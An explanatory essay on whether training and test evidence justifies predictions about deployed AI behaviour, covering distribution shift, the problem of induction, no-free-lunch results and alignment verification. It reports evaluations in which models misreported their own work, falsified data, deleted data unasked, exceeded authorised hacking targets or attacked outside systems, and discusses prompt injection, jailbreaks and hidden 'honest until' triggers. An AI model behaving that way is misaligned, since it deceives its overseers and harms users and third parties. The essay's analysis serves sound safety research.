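# Does evidence from training justify predictions of how an AI system will behave once deployed?

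## What is being predicted, and what can change between training and use?

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. Its developers train and test it under controlled conditions, but other people then use it in uncontrolled ones. *Training-time evidence* is everything the developers know about a system before release: its training data and methods, its scores on test questions, and its behaviour in trials. *Deployment* is real use of the trained system, outside training and testing. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan ask whether good performance in training can ever justify relying on a model in deployment.

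A developer can predict that its AI assistant will not deceive users. The assistant can make the same prediction if a user asks, and its answer is then a *self-prediction*. The two predictions may be worded identically, but their grounds differ. The developer has training records and test results. The assistant has only produced an answer, and training shaped both that answer and the conduct it describes, so it is an open question whether the answer carries any information about the conduct.

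Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) note in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that a correct prediction can rest on bad grounds, and that an unlikely outcome can follow a sound forecast. Philosophers use the word *warrant* for what makes a prediction justified, as opposed to merely confident or lucky.

The prediction also needs to state the conditions under which it holds. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of how often the model misreports its own programming work, for instance by claiming checks it never ran. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this about four times as often as Astra. But OpenAI picked tasks likely to bring out dishonesty, so it does not expect the measured rates to match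 those in real use. It also ran the test without the standing instructions against deception that its own products give the model. In another test reported in the card, run by the outside evaluator Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would do. A prediction that Astra will not deceive therefore means little unless someone specifies which prompts it covers.

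### How developers train and test a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the usual stages of development. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, a neural network (many simple units joined by connections of varying strength) processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, to reduce its mistakes. In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower sets of examples, or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. They then build the model, such as GPT-5, into a product, or system, such as ChatGPT, with filters, web access and other tools. A test of the model alone is therefore evidence about only one component of what people will use.

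Grote and colleagues explain the statistics with a simpler case, a spam filter. Each example is a pair (X, Y), an email and its correct label. The pairs come at random from a *distribution* P, which specifies how likely each combination of email and correct label is. Training searches a large family of functions for a function f that assigns a label to each email. The true accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a fresh pair from P.

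A high score on the training examples shows little by itself, because a deep neural network can fit pure noise and then fail on new noise. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learned patterns hold for new data, can rule out this outcome if the family of functions being searched has limited *capacity*, meaning roughly that a small change in the data does not much change which function fits best. Straight lines have lower capacity than fifth-degree polynomials, for which moving a single point may greatly change the best-fitting curve. Deep learning often searches families with no such limit, and there, according to Grote and colleagues, the theory provides no interesting guarantee from training scores.

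Developers therefore use *held-out data* instead. They split their examples at random, train on one part, and don't use the other part, the test set, until they have chosen f.

As a rule, developers should use a test set only once. Suppose a thousand programs answer 100 yes-or-no questions by flipping coins. The best of them will typically get about 66 right, and anyone who reports that score as the program's accuracy overstates it by 16 points. Developers run the same risk whenever they try many versions of a model on one test set and keep the winner. If they also alter the model after each look at the score, information about the test gets into the model. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) gives the example of machine learning competitions, in which teams submit repeatedly against the same held-out data. Developers usually avoid the problem by comparing candidates on a third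 portion of the data and leaving the test set untouched until the end, as Freiesleben and Grote describe in *Beyond generalization* (2023).

Researchers break the rule all the time. Statisticians wanted test sets locked in a vault, as *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* recounts, and practitioners put them on the internet, where the field made rapid progress on them anyway. What held up was the ranking of models: an image classifier that beat its rivals on one dataset tended to beat them on others. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. That is awkward for anyone forecasting deployment, who usually needs the figure. "Astra misreports its work a quarter as often as Sol" is a comparison, and might survive a change of setting that makes both underlying rates worthless as forecasts. (For language models tested on many tasks at once, even the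 rankings have become less stable.)

Models trained on the internet raise another problem, data contamination, because their training data may include the test questions. Grote and colleagues wonder whether "unseen data" still means anything for a model trained on nearly everything. One remedy is to create the test after training ends, as OpenAI did with several of its tests of Astra's conduct.

### What a test score guarantees

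Suppose the developers have kept the rule, and each of their N test items is an independent random draw from P. Write a for the true accuracy of f and â for its measured accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent random quantities, then gives

$$\Pr(|\hat{a} - a| > e) \le 2\exp(-2Ne^2).$$

With 10,000 items and a margin e of 0.02, the exponent is −8 and the bound is about 0.0007, so fewer than one in a thousand such tests will be off by more than two percentage points. With a one-point margin and the same 10,000 items, the bound rises to 0.27. Halving the margin at the same confidence takes four times as many items.

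The guarantee applies to the sampling procedure before anyone draws the sample. The sample actually drawn may happen to be extremely unrepresentative, and we can't tell from the inequality whether it is.

The result is useful because it holds for any model, from a ten-line spam filter to a network with a trillion weights that nobody understands. Its only assumptions are about the data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. If all three hold, the measured error is a good estimate of the model's average error over endlessly many new cases *from that distribution*.

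So the test result justifies a prediction about deployment only if deployed cases come from P, the distribution that supplied the test items. If they come from another distribution, Q, the test still estimates accuracy under P, but nothing follows about accuracy under Q. Collecting a million more test items from P would make the estimate for P more precise without showing how accurate the system is under Q.

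It is hard even to say what Q is for a chat assistant. Mukundan and colleagues argue that past conversations are not enough to identify the process that will generate future ones, because what users type depends on their own choices, the interface and the model's last reply. It is therefore hard to justify the assumption that future conversations will follow any particular probability distribution. They accept that a defensible model of the inputs may be possible for a bounded workflow, but argue that benchmark averages have no such basis in open-ended chat.

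### How the distribution can change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution in training or testing and the one in deployment. Every case has an input x and a correct answer y, and there are two ways to factor its probability:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three pure types of shift by letting one factor change while its partner stays fixed.

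In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), stays the same. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light, which affected the images but not the disease.

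In *label shift*, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. During flu season, more of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu patients look the same as they did in summer. A model that catches 60% of flu cases and correctly clears 95% of other patients would be about 93% accurate when one patient in twenty has flu, but only 84.5% accurate when three in ten do.

*Conditional shift*, also known as concept shift, is a change in P(y | x), the right answer for a given input. In 2020 a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were strong signs of COVID-19; by late 2022 the virus had mutated and they were much weaker signs. (Freiesleben and Grote classify this as label shift, but the symptoms of infected people had themselves changed, which the definition of label shift excludes.) Conditional shift is the worst of the three because the old data may contain no information about the new answers. It is also common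 when the inputs leave out a factor that affects the outcome. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), shifts in image recognition are mostly changes in the inputs, since people label a given picture consistently, whereas conditional shift is common in tables of facts about people or places, since the same recorded facts can go with different outcomes when an unrecorded factor differs.

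These definitions describe what changes. Freiesleben and Grote also sort the threats by cause, and Grote and colleagues adopt their list. Some shifts are natural, such as those caused by seasons, viruses or new cameras. Others come from the system's own use, which is called performativity. For example, a lender adopts a model that estimates which applicants will default, and at first its predictions are fair across social groups. Within months, better-off applicants have learned how to game it, and marginalised groups are paying higher interest. No test before release could have sampled those applications, because applicants did not yet have a model to respond to.

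*Shortcut learning* is a flaw in the model that a distribution shift exposes. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that uses grass to predict "cow", which works well as long as cows stand in fields. The standard test doesn't detect the flaw, because a random split puts similar grassy pictures in the training and test sets. Mukundan and colleagues make this point about such artefacts in general. The score is accurate for the test distribution, but the classifier lacks the ability that people infer from it.

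Finally, someone may deliberately choose inputs to make the system fail. A coloured patch placed in a scene has disabled the motion-sensing component of self-driving cars. Attacks on assistants include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email that the model reads. An attacker looks for the worst case instead of sampling from a distribution, and can try more than once, so testers often measure success over repeated attempts. In trials by the security firm Gray Swan that OpenAI cites, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 injection attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for Sol.

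No counterpart to Hoeffding's inequality holds under these changes without further assumptions. Researchers instead test for *robustness*, which Freiesleben and Grote define as performance that stays within a stated tolerance under a stated range of changes. A diagnostic aid needs a tighter tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers.

Grote and colleagues consider two further sources of warrant. The first is a model's history of correct outputs. On a view called computational reliabilism, users may trust a model with such a history if it is backed by formal validation, robustness tests, a record of successful implementations and the trust of relevant experts. They worry that this presupposes a well-ordered field with settled standards, which new models tend to unsettle. The second source is inspection of the model's inner workings, which can directly reveal that it relies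 on a shortcut, but the inspection tools are unreliable and sometimes disagree. Grote and colleagues conclude that neither the technical tools nor the concepts needed for clean guarantees exist yet.

### Average accuracy, rates of behaviour and catastrophic acts

How much a shift matters depends on what is being predicted. "The system is reliable" can mean that it is accurate on average, that some bad behaviour stays below a certain rate, or that it will never do something catastrophic. People easily confuse these claims, but the same evidence can support one without establishing the others.

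Average accuracy is the measure least sensitive to changes between training and use. If 1% of deployed cases are of an entirely new kind, average accuracy changes by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets them all wrong. A high average therefore doesn't assure the people with those cases that the model will handle them well.

Rates of rare behaviour are far more sensitive to changes in the mix of tasks. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it continue 54,218 past tasks from OpenAI employees, a method known as *deployment simulation*. An automated monitor flagged 34 of the results, or 0.063%, for serious misconduct such as deleting cloud data without asking. If 1% of deployed tasks were of a new kind that always triggered this behaviour, the rate would rise about seventeenfold. Even without such a shift, Hoeffding's inequality is too loose here, because its margin for 54,218 tasks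 at 99.9% confidence is about 0.8 percentage points, some thirteen times the measured rate. Sharper bounds exist for rare events. OpenAI treats the figure as evidence about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety among the public, because the distribution of tasks differs between the two.

A single case would refute the claim that a system will never commit a catastrophic act. If the chance is one in a million per conversation, at least one such act is almost certain over ten million independent conversations. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, invites users to delegate with greater confidence and cites a test in which Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for Sol. The system card explains that the test involved two planted services during unusually hard hacking puzzles, and that a zero there does not establish that Astra would respect every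 boundary elsewhere. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behaviour.

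Some developers state the catastrophic claim as a judgement of risk. When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. The usual check on stated probabilities is *calibration*, which means that about 80% of the things a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen. A developer has almost no record to check if it issues only a few ratings a year, in words, for an event it expects never to see.

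## Can past behaviour ever justify a prediction about new conditions?

A test score supports a forecast about deployment only if deployed cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, and before release nobody has seen a deployed case. Developers who assume that they will are reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, which philosophers call *induction*. David Hume argued in 1739 that no reasoning could justify this step, and philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him.

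### Hume's argument

Bread has nourished us so far, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. Hume asked what gets us from the first claim to the second. The reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* runs roughly as follows:

1. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Call this the Uniformity Principle.
2. An argument for the principle must rest either on pure reasoning or on experience.
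3. Pure reasoning can establish only what we would contradict ourselves by denying. But we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change and the next loaf will poison us.
4. An argument from experience ("nature has been uniform so far, so it will go on being uniform") already assumes the principle.
5. So there is no argument for the principle, and inferences that presuppose it have no justification.

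Hume thought that custom, a kind of natural instinct, leads us to expect future cases to resemble past ones, and that it serves us well. He did not suggest that anyone stop relying on it. Scholars still dispute whether he meant that inductive inferences are unjustified or only that reasoning doesn't produce them.

Developers run into step 4 of Hume's argument when they defend a forecast by pointing to the success of earlier forecasts. They might say that their test results carried over for the last five releases, but applying that record to the sixth release still assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. However, Hume's argument counts equally against every prediction about the world, so it gives us no reason to trust predictions about an AI system less than the prediction that bread will nourish us.

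### "Honest" and "honest until"

Even if we grant that the future will resemble the past, we still have to say in what respect. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue", which Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* applies to machine learning. Something is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time t, or blue and not observed before t. Every emerald seen before t is therefore both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but if all emeralds are grue, the first one dug up after t will be blue.

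Whether "grue" or "green" is more complicated depends on which words we start with, as Goodman pointed out. If we start with "green" and "blue", we have to mention a time to define "grue". But let *bleen* mean blue if observed before t and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if observed before t, and bleen otherwise".

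Here is an AI version. Let C be a condition that no test has included, such as real control of a country's power grid. Compare the hypothesis that an assistant is honest (H₁) with the hypothesis that it is honest until C arises (H₂), and let D be a record of honest conversations outside C. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}.$$

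Everything in D is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the middle fraction equals 1. A developer who starts out thinking H₁ is 99 times as likely as H₂ should still think so after ten million honest conversations. The conversations are evidence against other hypotheses, for instance that the assistant lies one time in a hundred. But to change the odds between H₁ and H₂, the developer needs data from C or another kind of evidence, such as knowledge of how training shapes a network.

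Testers can never cover every condition, but they learn more by varying the conditions than by running more tests under the same ones. A test under a new condition can rule out hypotheses that the assistant's behaviour changes there, which another thousand tests under the old conditions cannot do.

One reply to Goodman compares policies for guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an inquirer who conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald turns up, then switches to the matching version of "grue". If the only possibilities are that all emeralds are green or that all are grue for some t, this inquirer eventually settles on the truth. A rival who always predicts that the next emerald will be blue never settles on "all green", even if it is true. This gives us a reason to prefer the ordinary policy that doesn't depend on which vocabulary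 we use.

This result depends on the list of possibilities, however, and for some other lists the same analysis supports projecting "grue". Correcting a mistake may also be harmful in practice. The inquirer corrects the mistake by seeing a blue emerald, but with an AI system that controls a power grid, the equivalent observation may be the disaster that the forecast was supposed to rule out.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

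The computer scientist David Wolpert expressed these worries mathematically in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain his result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. Suppose that the kind of bowl determines whether it is tasty, and that a learner has tried six kinds and found none of them tasty. What should the learner predict about the other two?

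There are four possibilities for the two untried kinds. The table gives the number of mistakes that three different learners would make in each.

| Truth about the two untried kinds | Learner guesses bad, bad | Learner guesses tasty, tasty | Learner guesses bad, tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| bad, tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tasty, bad | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| tasty, tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

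If the four possibilities carry equal weight, every learner expects to get one of the two kinds wrong, which is no better than tossing a coin, so they have learned nothing about the seventh bowl from six bad ones. The same is true of predictions over time. Three days of breakfasts have eight possible histories, and there are 128 possible rules for guessing each day's result from the days before. Every rule is right every day in exactly one of the eight histories and wrong every day in exactly one other.

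The general theorem for two labels is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D\sim\,\mathcal U,\;S\sim\mathcal D^n}\big[L_{\mathcal D\setminus S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12 .$$

Here A is any learning algorithm, S is a training sample of n cases from a situation 𝒟, and L is the error rate on cases outside the sample. 𝒰 spreads probability evenly over all possible situations. The result seems to undermine developers' ordinary practice of keeping whichever candidate model does best on held-out data (cross-validation is one form of this). According to Wolpert, keeping the one that does *worst* has just as much formal justification.

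*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that we face the same problem when we try to learn from experience which situations to expect. We can treat each whole learning problem we have solved as a single data point, and the next problem as an unseen one. The same counting then applies, which makes this a quantitative version of step 4 of Hume's argument. If all continuations have equal weight, our past successes are no evidence about the next problem.

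The theorem's conclusion depends on weighting all labellings equally. The mathematician George Boole noticed in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, whatever colour the others are, then we learn nothing about the rest by drawing some of them. Anyone who weights all labellings equally makes the same assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the theorem as trivial when it is taken as a claim about all learning, because it then means only that every method is equally bad in a world where nobody can learn anything.

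Wolpert answered that the burden is on an algorithm's users to show that the true weights favour it. This rule of debate seems backwards to me, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject it.

 In their view it is Wolpert who owes a reason for the equal weights, and he has not given one.

A weaker result holds without the equal weights. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Every such algorithm therefore has an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to extrapolate in some ways rather than others, and it succeeds only where that bias fits the situation.

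### What people must know besides the data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the sceptical reading misdescribes how people use learning algorithms. Many standard algorithms take as input both the data and a model of the problem that the user has chosen. Someone who fits a straight line to a scatter of points has chosen the model that some straight line will fit well enough, and the algorithm finds the line with the smallest error. Learning theorists can then prove that, with enough data from one distribution, the result will be nearly as good as the best straight line. This justifies choosing the line with the smallest error over the one with the largest, *relative to the model*. If no straight line comes close to the truth, the guarantee still holds but is of little use.

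The reply justifies the algorithms relative to a model, but developers still have to defend the model itself. They may be able to do this for a spam filter. But nobody has written down a credible model of all the situations a chat assistant will encounter, so this kind of justification isn't yet available for one.

A defensible model could come from particular facts about the subject. The philosopher John Norton argues that such facts, rather than a universal rule, justify inductive inferences. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can expect all bismuth to melt at that temperature, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. We can't generalize in the same way from a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so we need to know some chemistry to tell which to trust.

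Hume could ask how we learned that fact about elements. Norton accepts that we learned it by induction too, from further particular facts, but denies that the chain must end in a universal principle. Whether or not that satisfies a sceptic, developers can use his view to ask whether trained networks are more like bismuth or wax. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, cites work by D'Amour and colleagues on image recognition, language and medical imaging. D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way, with the same held-out scores, could behave very differently in deployment. These networks are like wax in that sharing a test score does not make them a kind whose members act alike in new conditions.

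Corfield applies similar reasoning to distribution shift. If we count the time of observation as an input, every prediction about tomorrow involves covariate shift, because no training example comes from tomorrow. We usually leave time out, but we need background knowledge to tell when we safely can. Leaves that are green in May, June and July give us no reason to expect green leaves in November. We can expect emeralds found in November to be green, because we know enough mineralogy and optics to see no way the date of discovery could affect their colour.

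Background knowledge can also matter more than the number of cases. If we see a single animal of an unknown species suckling its young, we can infer a great deal about the anatomy of the whole species. If the first 20 animals we see all have a bald patch, we suspect a local skin disease rather than a trait of the species. Corfield adds that when a classifier's inputs include the causes of the outcome, we have more reason to expect it to keep working when other things change. The classifier that used grass to recognise cows does not meet this condition, since grass does not make an animal a cow.

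All of this knowledge concerns features that people recognise, but a network may rely on others. Researchers have altered a photograph of a panda, too slightly for anyone to see, so that a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues which suggest that such errors come from real regularities, invisible to people, that help networks predict. Many had taken the errors as a sign that networks had memorised noise in their training data. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks only on images altered in this way, and the networks still did well on ordinary new photographs. When they removed the fragile features from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

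This matters for Goodman's riddle. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that we find "green" natural and "grue" unnatural because evolution shaped our senses to track properties that helped our ancestors survive, but networks did not evolve in this way. Buckner leaves open whether a network's odd features are aspects of the world that we cannot perceive or artefacts, like lens flare, that can also help with prediction. He calls for a theory that would distinguish the two. Until there is such a theory, developers can't assume that a network which has agreed with them on every test will extrapolate as they would.

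### Predictions that are the best available

Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, distinguish two inductions in every deployment. The model generalises from its training examples to the test set, and people then infer that the conditions in which they will use the model resemble those in which they tested it. Statistical learning theory cannot justify the second inference, because its theorems assume that the source of cases stays the same. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that nobody can show predictions about deployment to be reliable without circular reasoning, but that it may be possible to show they are optimal, meaning as good as any available alternative.

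They rely on a method from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz called *meta-induction*. A meta-inductivist watches several forecasting methods, keeps score, and predicts a weighted average of their predictions. After n rounds with m methods, a method that has earned a total success of a has the weight

$$w=e^{\eta a},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n+1}} .$$

Say that a company has two methods of forecasting how its models will behave after release, and that after 100 forecasts their total successes are 80 and 60. The better method then has about 108 times the weight of the other. For suitable ways of scoring predictions, Schurz proves that the meta-inductivist's success rate never falls further behind that of the best method than

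$$1.78\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}} .$$

The proof doesn't assume that nature is uniform, so it avoids the circularity in step 4 of Hume's argument. It holds even if the distribution shifts arbitrarily.

This guarantee is modest, however. With ten methods, the bound is about 8.5 percentage points after 1,000 rounds but 85 points after ten, which guarantees almost nothing. A developer that releases a few major models a year will have a similarly weak bound for a long time. The meta-inductivist also has to find out after each round which predictions came true. And if every available method is bad at forecasting deployment, the best of them is bad too. A developer that used the best available method can therefore answer a charge of carelessness, but users may still have little reason to rely on its forecast.

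Ebtekar and colleagues build a more ambitious argument on Schurz's idea. Suppose an unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. We have seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess f(x) = x and predict 0 for 0. But the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with totals wrapping round at 19 like hours on a clock, fits the three observations equally well and gives 9 for 0. The first function looks simpler, but simplicity depends on the language of description, as it did with "green" and "grue".

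Their proposal is to replace absolute simplicity with *accessibility*: give more weight to predictors that someone could specify with a short program, given all the information already at hand. In *Solomonoff induction*, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, an idealised predictor averages over all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues let those programs consult a store of background information q, and prove that

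$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; MI^q(p:x)+\text{constant}.$$

L is a predictor's total loss on the data x, M^q is the idealised predictor, and μ_p is any rival predictor with code p. MI^q(p : x) measures how much information about x is in p but not in q. A rival can therefore achieve a much lower loss than M^q only if its code already contained some of that information.

No computer can run this predictor, since that would require solving the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops). The theorem doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor may do badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would do substantially better. Like Schurz, they argue that their method is optimal, not that it is reliable. They also cite early evidence that real networks are also biased towards simple functions. In wide networks, for example,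 a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. If training does favour simple functions, that is the kind of fact about networks that Norton asks for, and it bears directly on the claim that tests can never show a model to be safe.

### Can testing ever show that a model is aligned?

The philosopher Arvan (2025) makes that claim in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an essay for Scientific American. Arvan compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both rules fit all the data up to that moment, so no earlier test could distinguish them. The date has now passed without any model taking power, which rules out the second rule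 as stated but not the same rule with a later date.

Arvan sets out the full argument in a paper in *AI & Society*. He extends it to interpretability, the study of a network's inner workings, because researchers must interpret what they find inside a network from a finite set of observations too. He also draws the stronger conclusion that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence there is, because misaligned rules that fit the data vastly outnumber aligned ones.

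The part about fitting the data is correct and follows from the calculation with H₁ and H₂ above. But the step from numbers of rules to probabilities is a mistake, because it works only if every rule has equal weight, the assumption that made learning impossible in the oatmeal example. There are also infinitely many rules on both sides, so counting them doesn't tell us which side is more probable. For example, "Tell the truth, and from 2031 prefer shorter sentences" is an aligned rule, and we can make endless variations on it.

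The argument also proves too much. Any record fits an endless supply of rival rules, and if that made trust unreasonable, we could not trust anything or anyone. The record of a bridge that has stood for 50 years fits both "stands" and "stands until next Tuesday", and an honest accountant's record fits both "honest" and "honest until the sum exceeds a million pounds". Arvan partly accepts this for people, and says that we should control AI as we control one another, with police, armies and social practices that deter bad behaviour. But our only evidence that deterrence works is its record, which also fits "deterrence works until midnight", so the argument undermines his remedy as much as it undermines the tests.

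We trust the bridge to hold next Tuesday because we know how steel carries loads and how it fails, and nothing in that knowledge suggests that the date matters. Defenders of testing can make a similar argument about the midnight rule. To follow it, a network would need a way to tell the date, a trigger and a second way of behaving, and nothing in ordinary training rewards it for having them. If training favours simple functions, a network is very unlikely to learn the midnight rule.

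But simplicity may count against the midnight rule without favouring the rule that developers intended. Suppose that human raters reward answers that they believe to be true. "Say what is true" and "say what raters will approve of" agree wherever the raters are right, but the second rule fits the training signal better where they are wrong. A network that generalised perfectly from that signal would reproduce the raters' errors along with their good judgement.

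Something like this has happened in experiments. Agarwal describes agents trained to play a video game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the end of the level. They learned to go to the end of the level rather than to get the coin. *“Emergent Misalignment” in LLMs*, by Schneier, reproduces the abstract of another study, in which researchers trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on matters unrelated to programming. Someone who saw only the training examples could easily have expected the models to learn something much narrower, such as "write insecure code when asked for code".

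So the rival hypotheses that deserve attention are the few that training itself encourages. Unlike with the midnight rule, a tester can often set up cases where these rivals predict different behaviour, such as by moving the coin or asking questions on which the raters were wrong. This works provided that someone thinks of the rival and can safely create the case that would expose it. Arvan's stronger argument is that no model has ever had real power over humanity. Researchers can simulate control of critical infrastructure, but they need support from outside the tests to infer how a model would behave with real control, especially if it can tell the simulation from the real thing.

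### Guarantees for every input and forecasts about likely inputs

Could developers prove that a system is safe instead of testing it? Programmers don't have to trust a sorting program because it has sorted many lists. They can prove that it will sort any list. Agarwal argues that no comparable certificate is possible for alignment, because a procedure for issuing certificates cannot have all of these properties:

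- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Generality*: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers every possible input.
- *Tractability*: it finishes in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal calls this a trilemma because a procedure can supposedly have any two of the properties but not all three. The three parts of the argument are not equally strong.

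A sound and general procedure must solve a very hard computational problem. For simple networks the problem is NP-complete, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most experts reject. For systems that can carry out any computation, no method exists at all. These established results apply to a single procedure that must give the right verdict on *every* system. No program can correctly decide for every program whether it will halt, but we can easily prove that some programs do. Similarly, developers might prove something about one network, especially if they had designed it to make the proof easy.

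Agarwal argues that a general and tractable procedure has time to examine only finitely many inputs. Two systems can agree on all of those inputs and differ on others, so the procedure will sometimes certify the wrong one. This is Goodman's riddle again, and it is a sound objection to any procedure that checks only a system's inputs and outputs. A procedure that also reads the network's weights has more evidence, since two systems that behave differently on some input must have different weights.

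Agarwal's argument against combining soundness with tractability fails. Swapping two neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes its internal layout but not its output for any input. The original and rearranged networks therefore behave identically under every distribution shift, so Agarwal is wrong to assume that one could be aligned and the other not because they might respond differently to a shift. The studies that Agarwal cites concern networks that agree on their *training* inputs, which is a much weaker condition. The theorem also assumes elsewhere that alignment depends only on the function that a network computes, and no property can satisfy both assumptions. As stated, the trilemma therefore applies to no property, although the computational limits and the objection to black-box testing hold without it.

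Those limits rule out fast guarantees about every possible input. Engineers certify bridges only for stated loads and winds, and Agarwal agrees that similarly limited claims about AI remain possible. Developers can prove that a system meets a precise specification within a bounded range of inputs, or they can estimate how often it will fail on inputs from a particular distribution.

The estimate can be quite strong. Suppose that testers draw 10,000 conversations at random from a fixed distribution and find no failures. If the true failure rate were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean result would be

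$$(1-0.0003)^{10{,}000}\approx 0.05,$$

so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. Neither Goodman nor Arvan has an argument against this claim, because it concerns only conversations from the sampled distribution. To apply it to next month's users, the testers need grounds for thinking that those users will resemble the ones in the sample. They may well have some, such as knowledge of who the customers are and what they use the product for.

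Even then, the estimate doesn't rule out "honest until C". Suppose C arises in one conversation in a million, and the model always lies when it does. There is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 test conversations will include C, in which case the model will get a perfect score. The testers' claim that it fails less than 3 times in 10,000 will be true, but it will still lie whenever C arises.

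## What must be assumed about a shift before test results carry over?

Developers can often learn something about Q, the distribution of deployed cases, before release. A hospital can send them a thousand scans, or a trial group of users can send real messages, long before experts have worked out the right answers. In the best case, the developers would know the test distribution P completely, including the answers, and exactly how often each input occurs under Q. Could they then work out how accurate their system will be once deployed?

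Test results can't establish accuracy in deployment without an assumption about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that labeled training data and unlabeled deployment inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment if and only if some assumption about the shift settles Q(y | x), the probability of each answer y for each deployment input x. Anyone who knew Q(y | x) could pick the most likely answer every time, so predicting accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

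### The same observations, different accuracies

Suppose a program screens patients for a disease by checking for one warning sign, and answers "positive" whenever it finds the sign. In the test, half of the patients have the disease. The sign appears in 90% of the patients with the disease and 30% of those without it, so it appears in 60% of patients overall, and the program is right 80% of the time. In deployment, the sign appears in 84% of patients.

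Covariate shift assumes that the disease is as likely as before among patients with the sign, and likewise among patients without it. In the test, 75% of patients with the sign had the disease, and 87.5% of patients without it did not. If these rates still hold when 84% of patients have the sign, accuracy is 0.84 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.875 = 77%.

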